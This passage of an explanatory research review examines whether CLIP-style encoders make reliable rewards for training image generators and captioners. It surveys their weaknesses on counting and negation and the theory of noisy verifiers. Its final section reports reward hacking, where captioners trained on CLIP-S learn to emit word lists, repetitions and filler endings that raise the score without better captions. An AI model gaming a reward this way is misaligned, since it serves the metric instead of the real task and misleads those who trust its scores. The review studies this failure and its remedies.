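Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, removed such clues by drawing one to nine coloured shapes on a black background. A large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) got 21% right, against 11% for guessing. CoCa, a similar encoder also trained to write captions, got 48%. Adding nine shapes of another kind, size or colour cut CoCa's accuracy on magenta circles from 59% to 10%, as one would expect if it responds to the total number of shapes. A photo of three cats and four dogs might cause the same error.

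It is less clear how accuracy changes with the number of objects. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, CLIP searches for phrases such as "a photo of six dogs" often returned images with arbitrary numbers of objects when the requested number was above three, and the same images came up for several different numbers. CoCa's accuracy also generally fell as Alghisi and colleagues added shapes. But CLIP did better than CoCa on images with six, eight and nine shapes, despite being far worse overall, so it seems to be biased toward certain answers rather than counting.

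*Can CLIP Count Stars?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reason. The researchers drew images with different numbers of circles and measured the distances between the image vectors in nine versions of CLIP. The image vectors were close together whatever the number of circles, while the vectors for words naming very different numbers were further apart. If the image vector holds little information about number, a captioner's choice between "five" and "eight" still changes the score, but mostly because of where the vectors for those two words lie. The images contained only circles, so the effect may be weaker in real photos.

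In one clear error from *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, a search for "nine hearts" returned an image of eleven hearts with the numeral 9 printed on it. An image generator could raise its score by writing the number into the picture, and at least one has learned to do so.

### Why web captions teach number poorly

People rarely count things in captions. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* reports that for more than six objects, captions usually say "a group of" or "many". A filter searched the 400-million-image version of LAION for captions whose number matched the count of objects that a detector found. It kept over 158,000 images for "two" and around 100 for "ten".

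Kamath and colleagues searched the two-billion-image version and found number words in 8.8% of captions. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only 1.7% of all captions give the number of something visible. The other number words appear in dates, addresses and the like. They explain the scarcity of counts with an old idea from linguistics, that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, and few readers care whether a photo shows six cats or a group of cats.

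Habit seems to be a large part of why people leave counts out of captions. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 photos under different instructions. With the COCO instructions, 23% of captions included a count, compared with 39% when the instructions asked for counts.

Even an accurate number in a caption adds little to contrastive training, because the encoder can match a caption about three chihuahuas on a beach to its image by the nouns alone. More data therefore improves counting only slowly. Kamath and colleagues found that counting improved with training computation, but by extrapolation, reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more. *CountVideoBench* (October 2026) still describes counting as a known weakness of CLIP and SigLIP that video models built on them inherit.

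### The same caption with and without "not"

In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a simple test of negation on CelebA, a collection of face photos labelled with 40 attributes. For each attribute, such as wearing glasses, CLIP had to choose between a caption that affirms it and one that denies it with "not". They averaged the accuracy on faces with the attribute and on faces without it, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. A large CLIP model scored 60.8%. The same model picks the right label out of 1,000 for 73% of photos in ImageNet, a standard classification test, so recognising objects isn't the main difficulty.

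VALSE has a similar test, with pairs such as "There are animals" and "There are no animals". Parcalabescu and colleagues report 66.9% accuracy for CLIP. Park and colleagues ran the test on four versions of CLIP, and accuracy fell from 71% for the smallest to 65% for the largest.

Some other negation tests, including CREPE and CC-Neg, are much less useful. Park and colleagues point out that every negated caption in these two tests is false. A model can get full marks by rejecting any caption that contains "not", without looking at the picture.

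### NegBench and affirmation bias

The largest test is NegBench, from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025). It has 79,000 examples in 18 variations, drawn from labelled photos (COCO and VOC2007), video clips (MSR-VTT) and chest X-rays (CheXpert). Alhamoud and colleagues also generated 10,000 pairs of images in which only one image contains a certain object.

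Each example starts with a list of what the image contains and something plausible that it lacks. A template turns these into a caption, and a language model rewords most of the captions to sound natural. The examples are used in two tasks. In the retrieval task, the encoder has to find an image from a description that also mentions something absent from it. In the multiple-choice task, the encoder has to match an image to one of four captions. The correct caption is an affirmation ("This image includes A"), a negation ("This image does not include B") or a combination of both.

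On the multiple-choice task as a whole, most encoders scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was CLIP's 39% on COCO. SigLIP and larger versions of CLIP did no better. These averages combine very different scores for affirmative and negated captions. On VOC2007, CLIP got 82% of the questions right when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negated.

Guessing can't produce an accuracy of 3%. In an invented question with four captions, a photo shows a dog and no cat. If the encoder ignores the word "not", the captions reduce to the nouns on the right.

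| Caption | True? | Without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| This image does not include a cat | Yes | cat |
| This image does not include a dog | No | dog |
| This image includes a cat | No | cat |
| This image includes a cat but not a dog | No | cat, dog |

Given a photo of a dog, the encoder picks the caption "This image does not include a dog" because "dog" fits the photo best. It makes this mistake every time it recognises the dog, so its accuracy falls as it gets better at recognising dogs. Alhamoud and colleagues confirm that most of the encoders often chose captions stating that a visible object was absent. They use the term *affirmation bias* for this tendency to treat negated statements as affirmative.

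Kamath and colleagues found the same thing with attributes. They paired each of 800 pictures of single objects with four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]". Three captions deny an attribute the object has, and the correct one denies an attribute it lacks. The five OpenCLIP encoders scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, about half the 25% expected from guessing. Kamath and colleagues report that these scores are roughly the inverse of how well the encoders detect the attributes. Making the encoders bigger barely helped, perhaps because better recognition also makes the mistake more reliable.

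Models can learn even less about negation than about number from web captions. Park and colleagues found negation words in 0.70% of the captions in the 400-million-image LAION, and many of these negations were unrelated to the picture. For example, the caption under a picture of ribs was a promise that the cook will not fail with this technique. Kamath and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of captions in the larger LAION contain a negation that is true of the picture. When they asked people to caption photos, 2% of the captions contained a negation under the COCO instructions, and 52% did when people were asked to include one.

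### What retrieval scores measure

NegBench's retrieval results look much milder. The right photo was among CLIP's top five results 54.8% of the time with ordinary COCO captions and 48.0% of the time when a negation was added.

In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) argue that retrieval recall can't show whether an encoder understands negation. Recall counts only one photo per query as correct, the one the caption came from, but COCO has many similar photos. If the query asks for a clean kitchen with no person in it, several photos match, and recall marks all but one of them as wrong.

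An alternative to ordinary recall uses a large multimodal language model as a judge. The judge first checks that the retrieved photo fits the rest of the query, then that the excluded object is absent. CLIP's top result passed both checks for 40.3% of queries, compared with 24% by ordinary recall, so a large share of the apparent failures were good photos. A smaller judge gave almost the same figure, 39.4%.

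The two questions also show that most of CLIP's failures involved parts of the description other than the negation. Its top result passed the first question for 47.2% of queries, so only about 7% of queries failed on the negation alone. This doesn't establish that CLIP handles negation well, because the protocol doesn't measure how often a suitable photo would lack the excluded object anyway. One query is for a man doing a skateboard trick with no handbag visible. Few skateboarders carry handbags, so an encoder could pass this query while ignoring "no".

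The criticism makes it hard to interpret the retrieval figures, including the gains of some retrained encoders such as *HANCLIP* (Le, Durrant and colleagues, 2026). It doesn't affect the multiple-choice results, including the 3% figure, because each question has a fixed image and only one of the four captions is true.

### Where the text encoder handles "no"

CLIP's text encoder does carry information about the word "no". Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, traced this information using the VALSE pairs. They fed in a caption without the negation, such as "There are some giraffes", and replaced the activations at one layer and one word position with those from "There are no giraffes". If the score then moves towards that of the negated caption, that layer and position carry the information about negation.

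In the first three layers of CLIP's text encoder, the information about negation is at the word "no". At the fourth layer it moves to the end of the sentence, where CLIP reads off the caption's vector. Certain attention heads, the components that pass information between word positions, seem to move it. These heads respond to "no" just as strongly in the pairs that CLIP gets wrong as in those it gets right, so a failure to register the word doesn't explain the errors.

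CLIP's poor performance on the task limits the evidence, because Quantmeyer and colleagues' method works best on tasks that a model does reliably. They report CLIP's accuracy as 66.9% on 490 pairs in one place and 68.6% in another. Accuracy rose to 85% when they kept only images in which the object filled at least a tenth of the picture. Some of the errors may therefore come from failing to detect small objects rather than from processing language.

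Sammani and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell ordinary captions from negated ones using the text encoder's activations. It was at least 99% accurate at the fourth layer, and did better in the middle layers than in the last ones. The classifier only had to detect that a caption contained a negation, which is much easier than representing what the caption negates. When Alhamoud and colleagues plotted CLIP's final caption vectors, those for affirmative and negated captions overlapped. As with attribute binding, the text encoder has information that the cosine similarity between caption and image vectors hardly reflects.

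### Indifference or wrong preference

During training, an indifferent encoder does not reward the policy for correcting an error, while an encoder that prefers the wrong output rewards the policy for making one. The encoder is often indifferent in all four families of error, and in three of them it also prefers the wrong output in some cases. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with the rate for guessing in brackets.

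| Family | Closest to indifference | Wrong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | "To the left of" or "to the right of": 49% (50%) | No clear case |
| Attribute binding | Colours of three objects reassigned: 19% (17%) | A caption that repeats an object or colour wins for roughly a fifth of pictures |
| Number | One object or several: 56% (50%) | A printed numeral can outweigh the number of objects |
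| Negation | The same attribute with and without "not": 61% (50%) | A true negation against false captions: 3% and 12–13% (25%) |

A model can score near the guessing rate because it is indifferent between captions or because it has strong preferences that are right about half the time. For negation, Quantmeyer and colleagues provide more direct evidence by also reporting the gaps between scores, which show that CLIP was mostly indifferent. In 295 of the 490 pairs, the two captions' scores differed by no more than 1 on CLIP's scaled output, which is about 0.01 in cosine similarity if the scale is the usual factor of 100. CLIP clearly preferred the right caption in 153 pairs and the wrong one in 42.

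Cases where encoders consistently prefer a caption with the wrong word order are hard to find. In VALSE's test of who does what to whom, CLIP picked the right caption 69% of the time. But GPT-2, a language model that never saw the images, scored 77%, so part of CLIP's score may come from wrong captions that are implausible, such as one where a ball throws a tennis player.

An encoder that ignores words like "not" and "without" can cause both indifference and a preference for false captions. It gives "a man with a hat" and "a man without a hat" about the same score. It gives "a man without a hat" and "a man without a beard" different scores, and if the man has a hat and no beard, the false caption, "a man without a hat", scores higher.

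A captioner can mostly avoid the verifier's errors on negation by never writing "no". For a photo of an empty street, the verifier would probably score "a street with no cars" below "a street", because the word "cars" doesn't fit the picture. Training would then discourage true negations, so the captions would lose some detail but wouldn't become false.

If an encoder ignores "no", it scores a street full of cars higher than an empty one for the prompt "a street with no cars", and training against it pushes an image generator to draw what the prompt excludes. Evidence for this is weaker than the 3% suggests, because that figure comes from comparing captions for one image, whereas a generator's prompt is fixed and its images vary. Park and colleagues ran a test closer to the generator's situation. They gave the encoder a description containing a negation and two cut-outs from the same photo,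 showing objects of the same kind, only one of which fit the description. An encoder that used every word except the "not" should score below 50%, but four versions of CLIP scored between 57% and 59%. Either "not" has some effect, or other words in the descriptions gave the answer away.

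## The case that a weak verifier still teaches

An image generator trained on CLIP's score got better at counting and attribute binding, even though CLIP makes errors on both. Defenders of weak verifiers don't find this strange, because GRPO only compares outputs that the policy produced for the same input, so the verifier just has to rank the better ones higher more often than not. A generator that draws four vases correctly in half its attempts can already do this, and training only has to make the correct attempts more frequent.

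Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that a weak verifier can still teach text models, though they limit the claim to the settings they tested. The best evidence for images comes from *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method called Mask-GRPO.

### A generator trained on CLIP's score

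Luo and colleagues trained Show-o, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters that starts from a blank grid of image tokens and, at each step, fills in the ones it predicts with the highest confidence. For each training prompt, Show-o generated six images, and CLIP's scores for them were the rewards. The training prompts came from LAION, and none were in the style of GenEval, the test used after training. GenEval checks images with an object detector and was also a reward in Flow-GRPO. The table shows the share of images that passed.

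| GenEval skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Counting | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Colour of one object | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Position | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Overall | 0.53 | 0.73 |

These are large gains on a test that wasn't part of the reward. But the rise from 0.28 to 0.59 overstates how much the generator learned about attribute binding, because a picture can't pass the colour test unless both objects are in it. Show-o drew both objects only 52% of the time before training, and 90% after. If those rates also held for the colour prompts, the colours were right in about 54% of the pictures that had both objects before training (0.28 / 0.52) and about 66% after (0.59 / 0.90). On this rough estimate, about two thirds of the gain came from drawing both objects more often, which CLIP can judge well, though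 the gain in counting is harder to explain this way.

Luo and colleagues know that CLIP is weak at counting and binding. They attribute the gains to *relative correctness*, meaning that CLIP's score can be a poor measure of whether a picture is right and still move the policy in the right direction, "as long as it captures the relative trend" within a group.

To check this, they generated a correct picture for each of ten prompts, such as "a photo of four vases". They then used CLIP to score each picture against the prompt with the right number, half that number and double that number. The right number scored highest for all ten pictures. Its scores average 36.2 (the paper prints 35.2), compared with 31.0 for half and 31.7 for double.

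Choosing at random among three captions would get all ten right about once in 59,000 tries, so this wasn't luck. But a perfect score on ten prompts is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%. The choices were also easy. Nine of the ten prompts asked for two or four objects, and every wrong number was at most half or at least double the right one. A generator that fails to draw four vases probably draws three or five more often than eight, and the check didn't cover such close numbers.

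A bigger problem is that the check compares captions for one picture, while training compares pictures for one prompt. On Winoground, CLIP was much worse at choosing between pictures than between captions, and its image vectors for different numbers of circles were close together. A better check would score pictures of three, four and five vases against "a photo of four vases". Luo and colleagues also ran no such check for colours. The improved GenEval scores are therefore better evidence for their view than the experiment meant to explain them.

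The gain also depended on the training setup. The overall score reached only 0.62 with a KL penalty and 0.60 without a filter on the groups. The filter redraws a group of images when CLIP's scores for them are unusually close, because CLIP may then be unable to tell the good images from the bad. Part of the gain therefore came from skipping the comparisons in which CLIP's ranking was least informative. Luo and colleagues describe CLIP as "not sufficiently accurate to support further improvements".

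### Generators trained on PickScore

Several groups have used PickScore, a CLIP-based model of human preferences, to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and then tested the trained model on GenEval. Whether its scores look good depends on the baseline.

The baseline depends on whether the generator uses *classifier-free guidance*, a standard technique for generating images. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the untrained generator scores 0.24 on GenEval without guidance and 0.63 with it. A Flow-GRPO model, evidently the one trained on PickScore, scores 0.54, which is more than double the unguided baseline but below the guided one.

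The second comparison is fairer because Flow-GRPO uses guidance, and almost anyone using the untrained generator would too. In the same table, the model's aesthetic score rose from the guided baseline's 5.36 to 5.90, while its CLIP score fell from 0.285 to 0.280. These scores suggest that the pictures probably became more attractive but matched their prompts slightly less well.

In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) compared Flow-GRPO with their own variant, which rewards each generation step for how much it improves the predicted picture. The variant got a better result from the same generator and reward.

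| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Overall | Counting | Colours of two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, untrained | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| No guidance, Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Guidance, untrained | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guidance, Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Guidance, stepwise variant on PickScore | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Training without guidance improved the overall score about as much as guidance alone did. It raised counting to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guidance alone, but the score for the colours of two objects reached only 0.35, compared with 0.52. With guidance on, training still added 14 to 20 points to counting but only 7 to colours. This is decent evidence that a CLIP-based reward can improve counting, and weaker evidence that it improves attribute binding.

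The training prompts may explain why Savani and colleagues saw a gain with guidance while the table from Zheng and colleagues shows a loss. Savani and colleagues trained their guided models on GenEval's own dataset. For a prompt like "a photo of four clocks", good and bad pictures differ mainly in the clocks. More general prompts leave more room for differences in style. But neither group tested this explanation, and Mask-GRPO improved without any GenEval-style prompts.

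### CLIP as a judge of captions

In the best example for captions, *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) had small multimodal language models write several captions for each image and used CLIP to rank them. They kept pairs of captions that were similar in length but clearly different in score, then trained LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model with 7 billion parameters, to prefer the higher-scoring caption in each pair.

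LLaVA then mentioned far fewer objects that weren't in the picture. These fell from 7.8% to 3.7% of all the objects it mentioned, and the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 16.6%. It also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were in the pictures, 47.8% instead of 51.0%, but that drop looks too small to explain the improvement.

Ouali and colleagues had checked beforehand whether CLIP could correct the mistakes LLaVA was likely to make. GPT-4 wrote wrong versions of 1,000 good captions, and they kept the 256 to which LLaVA assigned a higher likelihood than the originals. CLIP scored the original higher in 83% of the cases with an invented object and in at least 59% of those with a wrong attribute or relation. This is good evidence that a verifier can be useful without being better than the policy overall, as long as it is right often enough when the policy is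 wrong.

The method did not work everywhere. After training, two smaller models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, answered yes-or-no questions about pictures better but hallucinated in slightly more of their descriptions (up from 8.9% to 10.8% and from 11.1% to 13.1%). The choice of encoder also mattered a lot. The smallest model's combined score on both kinds of test rose from 81.4 to 85.3 with the large, recent version of CLIP that Ouali and colleagues normally used, but fell to 79.8 with OpenAI's older ViT-L/14, so a verifier can evidently be too weak to help even when the pairs are carefully filtered.

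### Why random errors mostly cancel

There is also a mathematical argument for this view. Suppose every output is either right or wrong, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0. It rewards a wrong output with probability $a$, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right one with probability $b$, the false-negative rate. These probabilities don't depend on anything else about the output. On average, a right output then earns $1-b$ and a wrong one earns $a$, so the difference is

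$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

With a perfect verifier, the average reward is 1 higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones. If the verifier's two error rates, $a$ and $b$, are 0.2 and 0.1, the difference is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference affects the policy. Errors weaken the signal, but it still favours correct outputs as long as $a + b$ is below 1. At exactly 1 the reward carries no information about correctness, and above 1 it favours wrong outputs.

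Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this result to predict the course of training. If $p$ is the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, then in their simplified model of GRPO without a KL penalty

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{1-a-b}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Whenever $a + b$ is below 1, $p$ shrinks towards zero. More noise means slower learning, but the policy ends up in the same place. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose or fell depending on which side of 1 the sum was, as predicted.

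If the policy never produces a right output, $p$ is 1, the right-hand side of the equation is zero, and nothing improves. Noise also does more damage when right outputs are rare. With $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0.1, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong outputs is 70% of its noise-free size when half the outputs are right, but only 47% when one in ten is. Show-o started at 0.49 on counting and 0.11 on position, so on this account position should be harder to teach with a noisy verifier.

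CLIP gives graded scores instead of ones and zeros, but the same reasoning applies to a group of two outputs, one right and one wrong. GRPO gives the higher-scoring output an advantage of 1 and the other −1. If the selection error is $e$, the right output's average advantage is $(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$. SigLIP 2 Giant's selection error of 0.26 on two swapped colours leaves about half the signal. CLIP's 0.38 on VALSE's number test leaves about a quarter, and its 0.51 on left and right leaves nothing. These errors come from choosing between captions, so they are more relevant to training a captioner than to training an image generator.

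### Experiments with random errors

All the experiments that follow used text tasks. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right ones didn't. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. The model made this gain with only a fifth of the signal, since $1 - a - b$ is 0.2 when 40% of rewards are reversed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports these figures among many similar ones.

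Verifier errors reduce the gains from training much less than the gains from picking the best of several answers. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same unreliable verifier for both, with a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths. When the verifier was wrong 10% of the time, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain available with a perfect verifier, while selecting the best of 32 answers kept only 57%.

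Suppose only one of the 32 answers is right. The verifier will mistakenly accept about three of the 31 wrong ones, so the selected answer is usually wrong. But training averages over many groups and updates, so the mistakes largely cancel. The tests of encoders in the previous two sections all involve selection, so an encoder whose errors were random would do better as a reward than its test scores suggest.

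Hou argues that GRPO's normalisation exactly removes the loss of signal. That claim is too strong, because the standard deviation GRPO divides by includes the noise in the rewards. Hou's evidence is also limited, with only one run for the perfect verifier. With 30% of verdicts wrong, the two training runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain at an earlier checkpoint.

### Where the tolerance ends

How much verifier noise training can withstand depends on how the errors are grouped. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, with unit tests as the verifier. In one version, they reversed the results for a whole group of outputs at once with probability $p$. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. Average performance stayed within about 1 point of the noise-free result up to 20% noise and within about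 2 points at 30%, though the uncertainty allows for somewhat larger losses. It dropped substantially at 40%.

Corrupting outputs separately at a rate of just 10% lowered performance by about 4 points. This is closer to how CLIP errs, since it scores each output separately. Such errors change the ranking within a group, while reversing a whole group only reverses its order.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also reversed rewards one response at a time, with separate rates for false positives and false negatives. According to Gupta and Joshi, its losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Part of the damage may come from the training set-up, which left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. The paper proposes estimating the two error rates on held-out data and correcting the update for them.

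Several other results in the survey limit the claim that noise only slows learning. With a fixed amount of training, slower learning means a worse final model. With a KL penalty, the policy settles at a point that depends on the noise, so longer training doesn't necessarily close the gap. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, false positives did more harm than false negatives even when $1 - a - b$ was the same. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so Qwen's tolerance of noise may not be typical.

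Qwen can improve even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. One suggestion is that the model had already seen many of the test problems. A policy can therefore improve during training without learning much from the verifier. Luo and colleagues didn't train Show-o on random rewards for comparison, so their results can't rule out that something similar contributed to its gains.

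Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute some of the more optimistic findings. They show that training data described as 100% wrong in earlier work contained correct answers, and that removing them hurt performance. But the wrong answers in their data were mistakes the model itself tends to make, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments with random errors.

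The derivation assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for all outputs, and the known errors of contrastive encoders violate this assumption. An encoder may rank most captions well and still prefer false captions to true ones whenever the true one contains "not". Then $a + b$ is well below 1 on average, but it can be above 1 for captions with negation, and the same formula predicts that training makes the policy worse on those captions. Plesner and colleagues say that their random noise doesn't model persistent blind spots.

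## The case that the trained model exploits the verifier's errors

Training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, including outputs that the verifier scores high by mistake. Wrongly rewarded outputs that the policy produces only occasionally at first can therefore become common.

Suppose a captioner ends one caption in ten with a stray "area", and CLIP scores these captions 0.01 too high. When one appears in a group, it tends to get a larger advantage than it should. Unlike random errors, this error builds up, because the update makes such captions a bit more likely and later groups then contain more of them to reward.

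Captioners trained on CLIP's score have done something very close to exploiting its errors. The evidence for image generators is weaker, and most of it involves other verifiers.

### A captioner trained on CLIP-S

The clearest case is the captioner that Cho and colleagues trained in 2022 for *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*. This small model took image features from CLIP and wrote captions with a transformer of six encoder and six decoder layers. It first trained for 15 passes through the COCO photos to predict the next word of human-written captions (maximum-likelihood training), then for 25 more passes with a reward. Cho and colleagues compared four rewards: CIDEr, CLIP-S, a combination of the two, and CLIP-S plus a grammar score.

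They also built a test, FineCapEval, to measure how much detail captions contain. For each of 1,000 images, five people wrote phrases about the background, the objects and the relations between objects. Word recall is the average percentage of the words in these phrases that also appear in the caption. The retrieval column gives the percentage of captions for which CLIP ranks the captioned image first.

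| Training | CLIP-S | CIDEr | Retrieval | Background recall | Object recall | Relation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| CLIP-S | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIP-S | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4 | 13.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

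When CLIP-S was the only reward, it rose from 0.758 to 0.860, while CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 11.2. The captions start sensibly and then become incoherent. One for a photo of an airport mentions rows of parked planes and fog, then ends with "terminal window motion position area motionn".

This captioner scored well on the other measures. Its word recall was higher than the likelihood-trained model's in all three categories. CLIP ranked the right photo first for 42.5% of the captioner's captions, compared with 29.5% of human-written captions.

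But neither measure distinguishes a sentence from a list of words. Retrieval uses CLIP, so it misses the same errors as the reward. Word recall doesn't use CLIP, but it only checks whether each word occurs in the caption, so it doesn't penalize wrong word order, repetition, or objects that aren't in the picture. A developer who saw only these numbers could conclude that the model writes better captions than people do.

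Some of the gain was real, though, because training on CLIP-S made the captions more detailed as well as badly written. The version with the grammar score kept nearly all of the improvement in word recall and wrote proper sentences. Cho and colleagues had ten people compare its captions with those of the other models on 50 images. They preferred its captions in 51% of comparisons with the CIDEr-trained model and the other model's in 31%, with the rest ties. The result against the likelihood-trained model was closer, at 49% to 42%.

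Combining CLIP-S with CIDEr prevented the collapse but also removed most of the benefit. The resulting captioner scored almost the same as the model trained on CIDEr alone.

### Why CLIP rewards word lists

A verifier that treats a caption as a bag of words gives the captioner little incentive to write sentences. If adding "fog" to a caption raises the score, it hardly matters where the word goes or whether the sentence still makes sense. The captioner can keep adding words for things in the picture and repeat those that raise the score.

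This explains the lists and the repetition, but it doesn't fully explain the endings. The published captions for planes, cyclists, boats, a zebra and a dog end in words such as "motion", "stance" and "position", which don't name anything specific in the photos. If these words had no effect on CLIP's score, training would be unlikely to make them common. CLIP probably scores captions with these endings slightly higher for many different photos, which is a mistaken preference. Web captions rarely end this way, so CLIP had little opportunity to learn that such endings are bad.

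To fix the grammar, Cho and colleagues added a *grammar head*, a small network that reads CLIP's caption vector and estimates the probability $g$ that the caption is grammatical. Its positive examples were COCO captions. For the negative examples, a program damaged those captions by repeating, removing, inserting or replacing words, or by shuffling the whole caption. The head and CLIP's text encoder trained together on this task and on the usual contrastive one, while the image encoder stayed fixed. The captioner's reward was then

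$$R = 2 \times \text{CLIP-S} + g$$

Suppose a word list has a CLIP-S of 0.860 and a $g$ of 0.1, and a proper sentence has a CLIP-S of 0.793 and a $g$ of 0.9. The CLIP-S values are the averages from the table, and the values of $g$ are invented. The word list gets 1.82 and the sentence 2.49. The list gains 0.13 from its higher CLIP-S but loses 0.8 on grammar, so training favours the sentence.

The grammar head makes the captions readable, but it can't check whether they are true because it receives only the caption's vector, not the picture. "A cat chasing a dog" is as grammatical as "a dog chasing a cat", and random shuffling would almost never produce one from the other. The head therefore penalises errors that anyone would notice, but not swapped captions.

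### Later captioners

A laboratory in Modena has since found the same collapse with its own captioners. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, by Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024), compares CLIP-S with PAC-S++, their improved version of it. They made PAC-S++ by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO, with extra matching pairs made by an image generator and a captioning model. They first trained a captioner to predict human captions, then trained it for one pass through COCO with each reward.

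The table shows their results for a captioner that uses image features from the small CLIP. A caption "ends badly" if its last word is a preposition, an article or another word that shouldn't end a sentence.

| Reward | CLIP-S | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption | Captions that end badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 112.4 | 1.5 | 0.3% |
| CIDEr | 0.751 | 129.6 | 1.3 | 24.7% |
| CLIP-S | 0.844 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 99.2% |
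| PAC-S++ | 0.813 | 36.3 | 5.1 | 0.7% |

The repetition figures are better evidence of exploitation than the fall in CIDEr. A caption with twelve repeated words is bad by any standard, but CIDEr also drops when a caption is good but unlike the reference captions. People preferred Cho's grammar-trained captioner to the CIDEr-trained one even though its CIDEr was 54 points lower. In another comparison by Sarto and colleagues, human-written captions got a CIDEr of only 87.6.

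The form of the damage varies. With image features from a larger CLIP, the captioner trained on CLIP-S still repeated about 11 words per caption, but only 35% of its captions ended badly. Some of the filler, such as "area area" at the end of a caption about people on a bench, also appeared in captions from Cho's captioner.

Models can also exploit metrics that don't use contrastive encoders. A quarter of the captions from the CIDEr-trained model ended ungrammatically, as in "A street sign on the side of a." CIDEr rewards short word sequences that also appear in the human captions, so the extra "of a" probably raised the score even though it left the sentence unfinished.

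Training on PAC-S++ did much less damage than training on CLIP-S, although the two metrics perform similarly in an ordinary test of caption metrics. On one set of expert ratings, the rank correlation with human judgement was only 3.3 points higher for PAC-S++. The raters judged existing captions, and hardly any of those can have resembled the captions a policy writes after training on CLIP-S. A small advantage on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well a verifier will work as a reward.

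*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, reports that the captioner seems to "hack the metric" within a few steps. The three typical failures are captions that stop too early ("a man playing with a cat in"), repeat the last word, or describe the same thing twice. Moratelli and colleagues also measured 5.6 repeated words per caption in Cho's captioner trained on CLIP-S alone, so the problem isn't limited to their own training set-up.

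Their remedy, Self-Cap, fine-tunes the verifier on captions that exploit it. They first trained captioners on CLIP-S and an earlier version of PAC-S++, using the variants of both scores that also take reference captions. Then they fine-tuned CLIP with these models' captions as extra negatives and used the result as the reward for a new captioner. With image features from the small CLIP, repetition fell from 11.2 words per caption with plain CLIP-S to 2.6 with Self-Cap.

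Negatives from the captioners worked much better than artificial ones. When Moratelli and colleagues made negatives by randomly repeating, removing, swapping or replacing words in COCO captions, the new captioner reached a CIDEr of 41.2. With the captioners' own mistakes as negatives, it reached 81.4. Random damage probably missed many of the exploits that the policy had learned. Training with Cho's grammar head reached 71.0 with artificial damage, but that head scored grammar separately from the match with the image, and the captioner was different.

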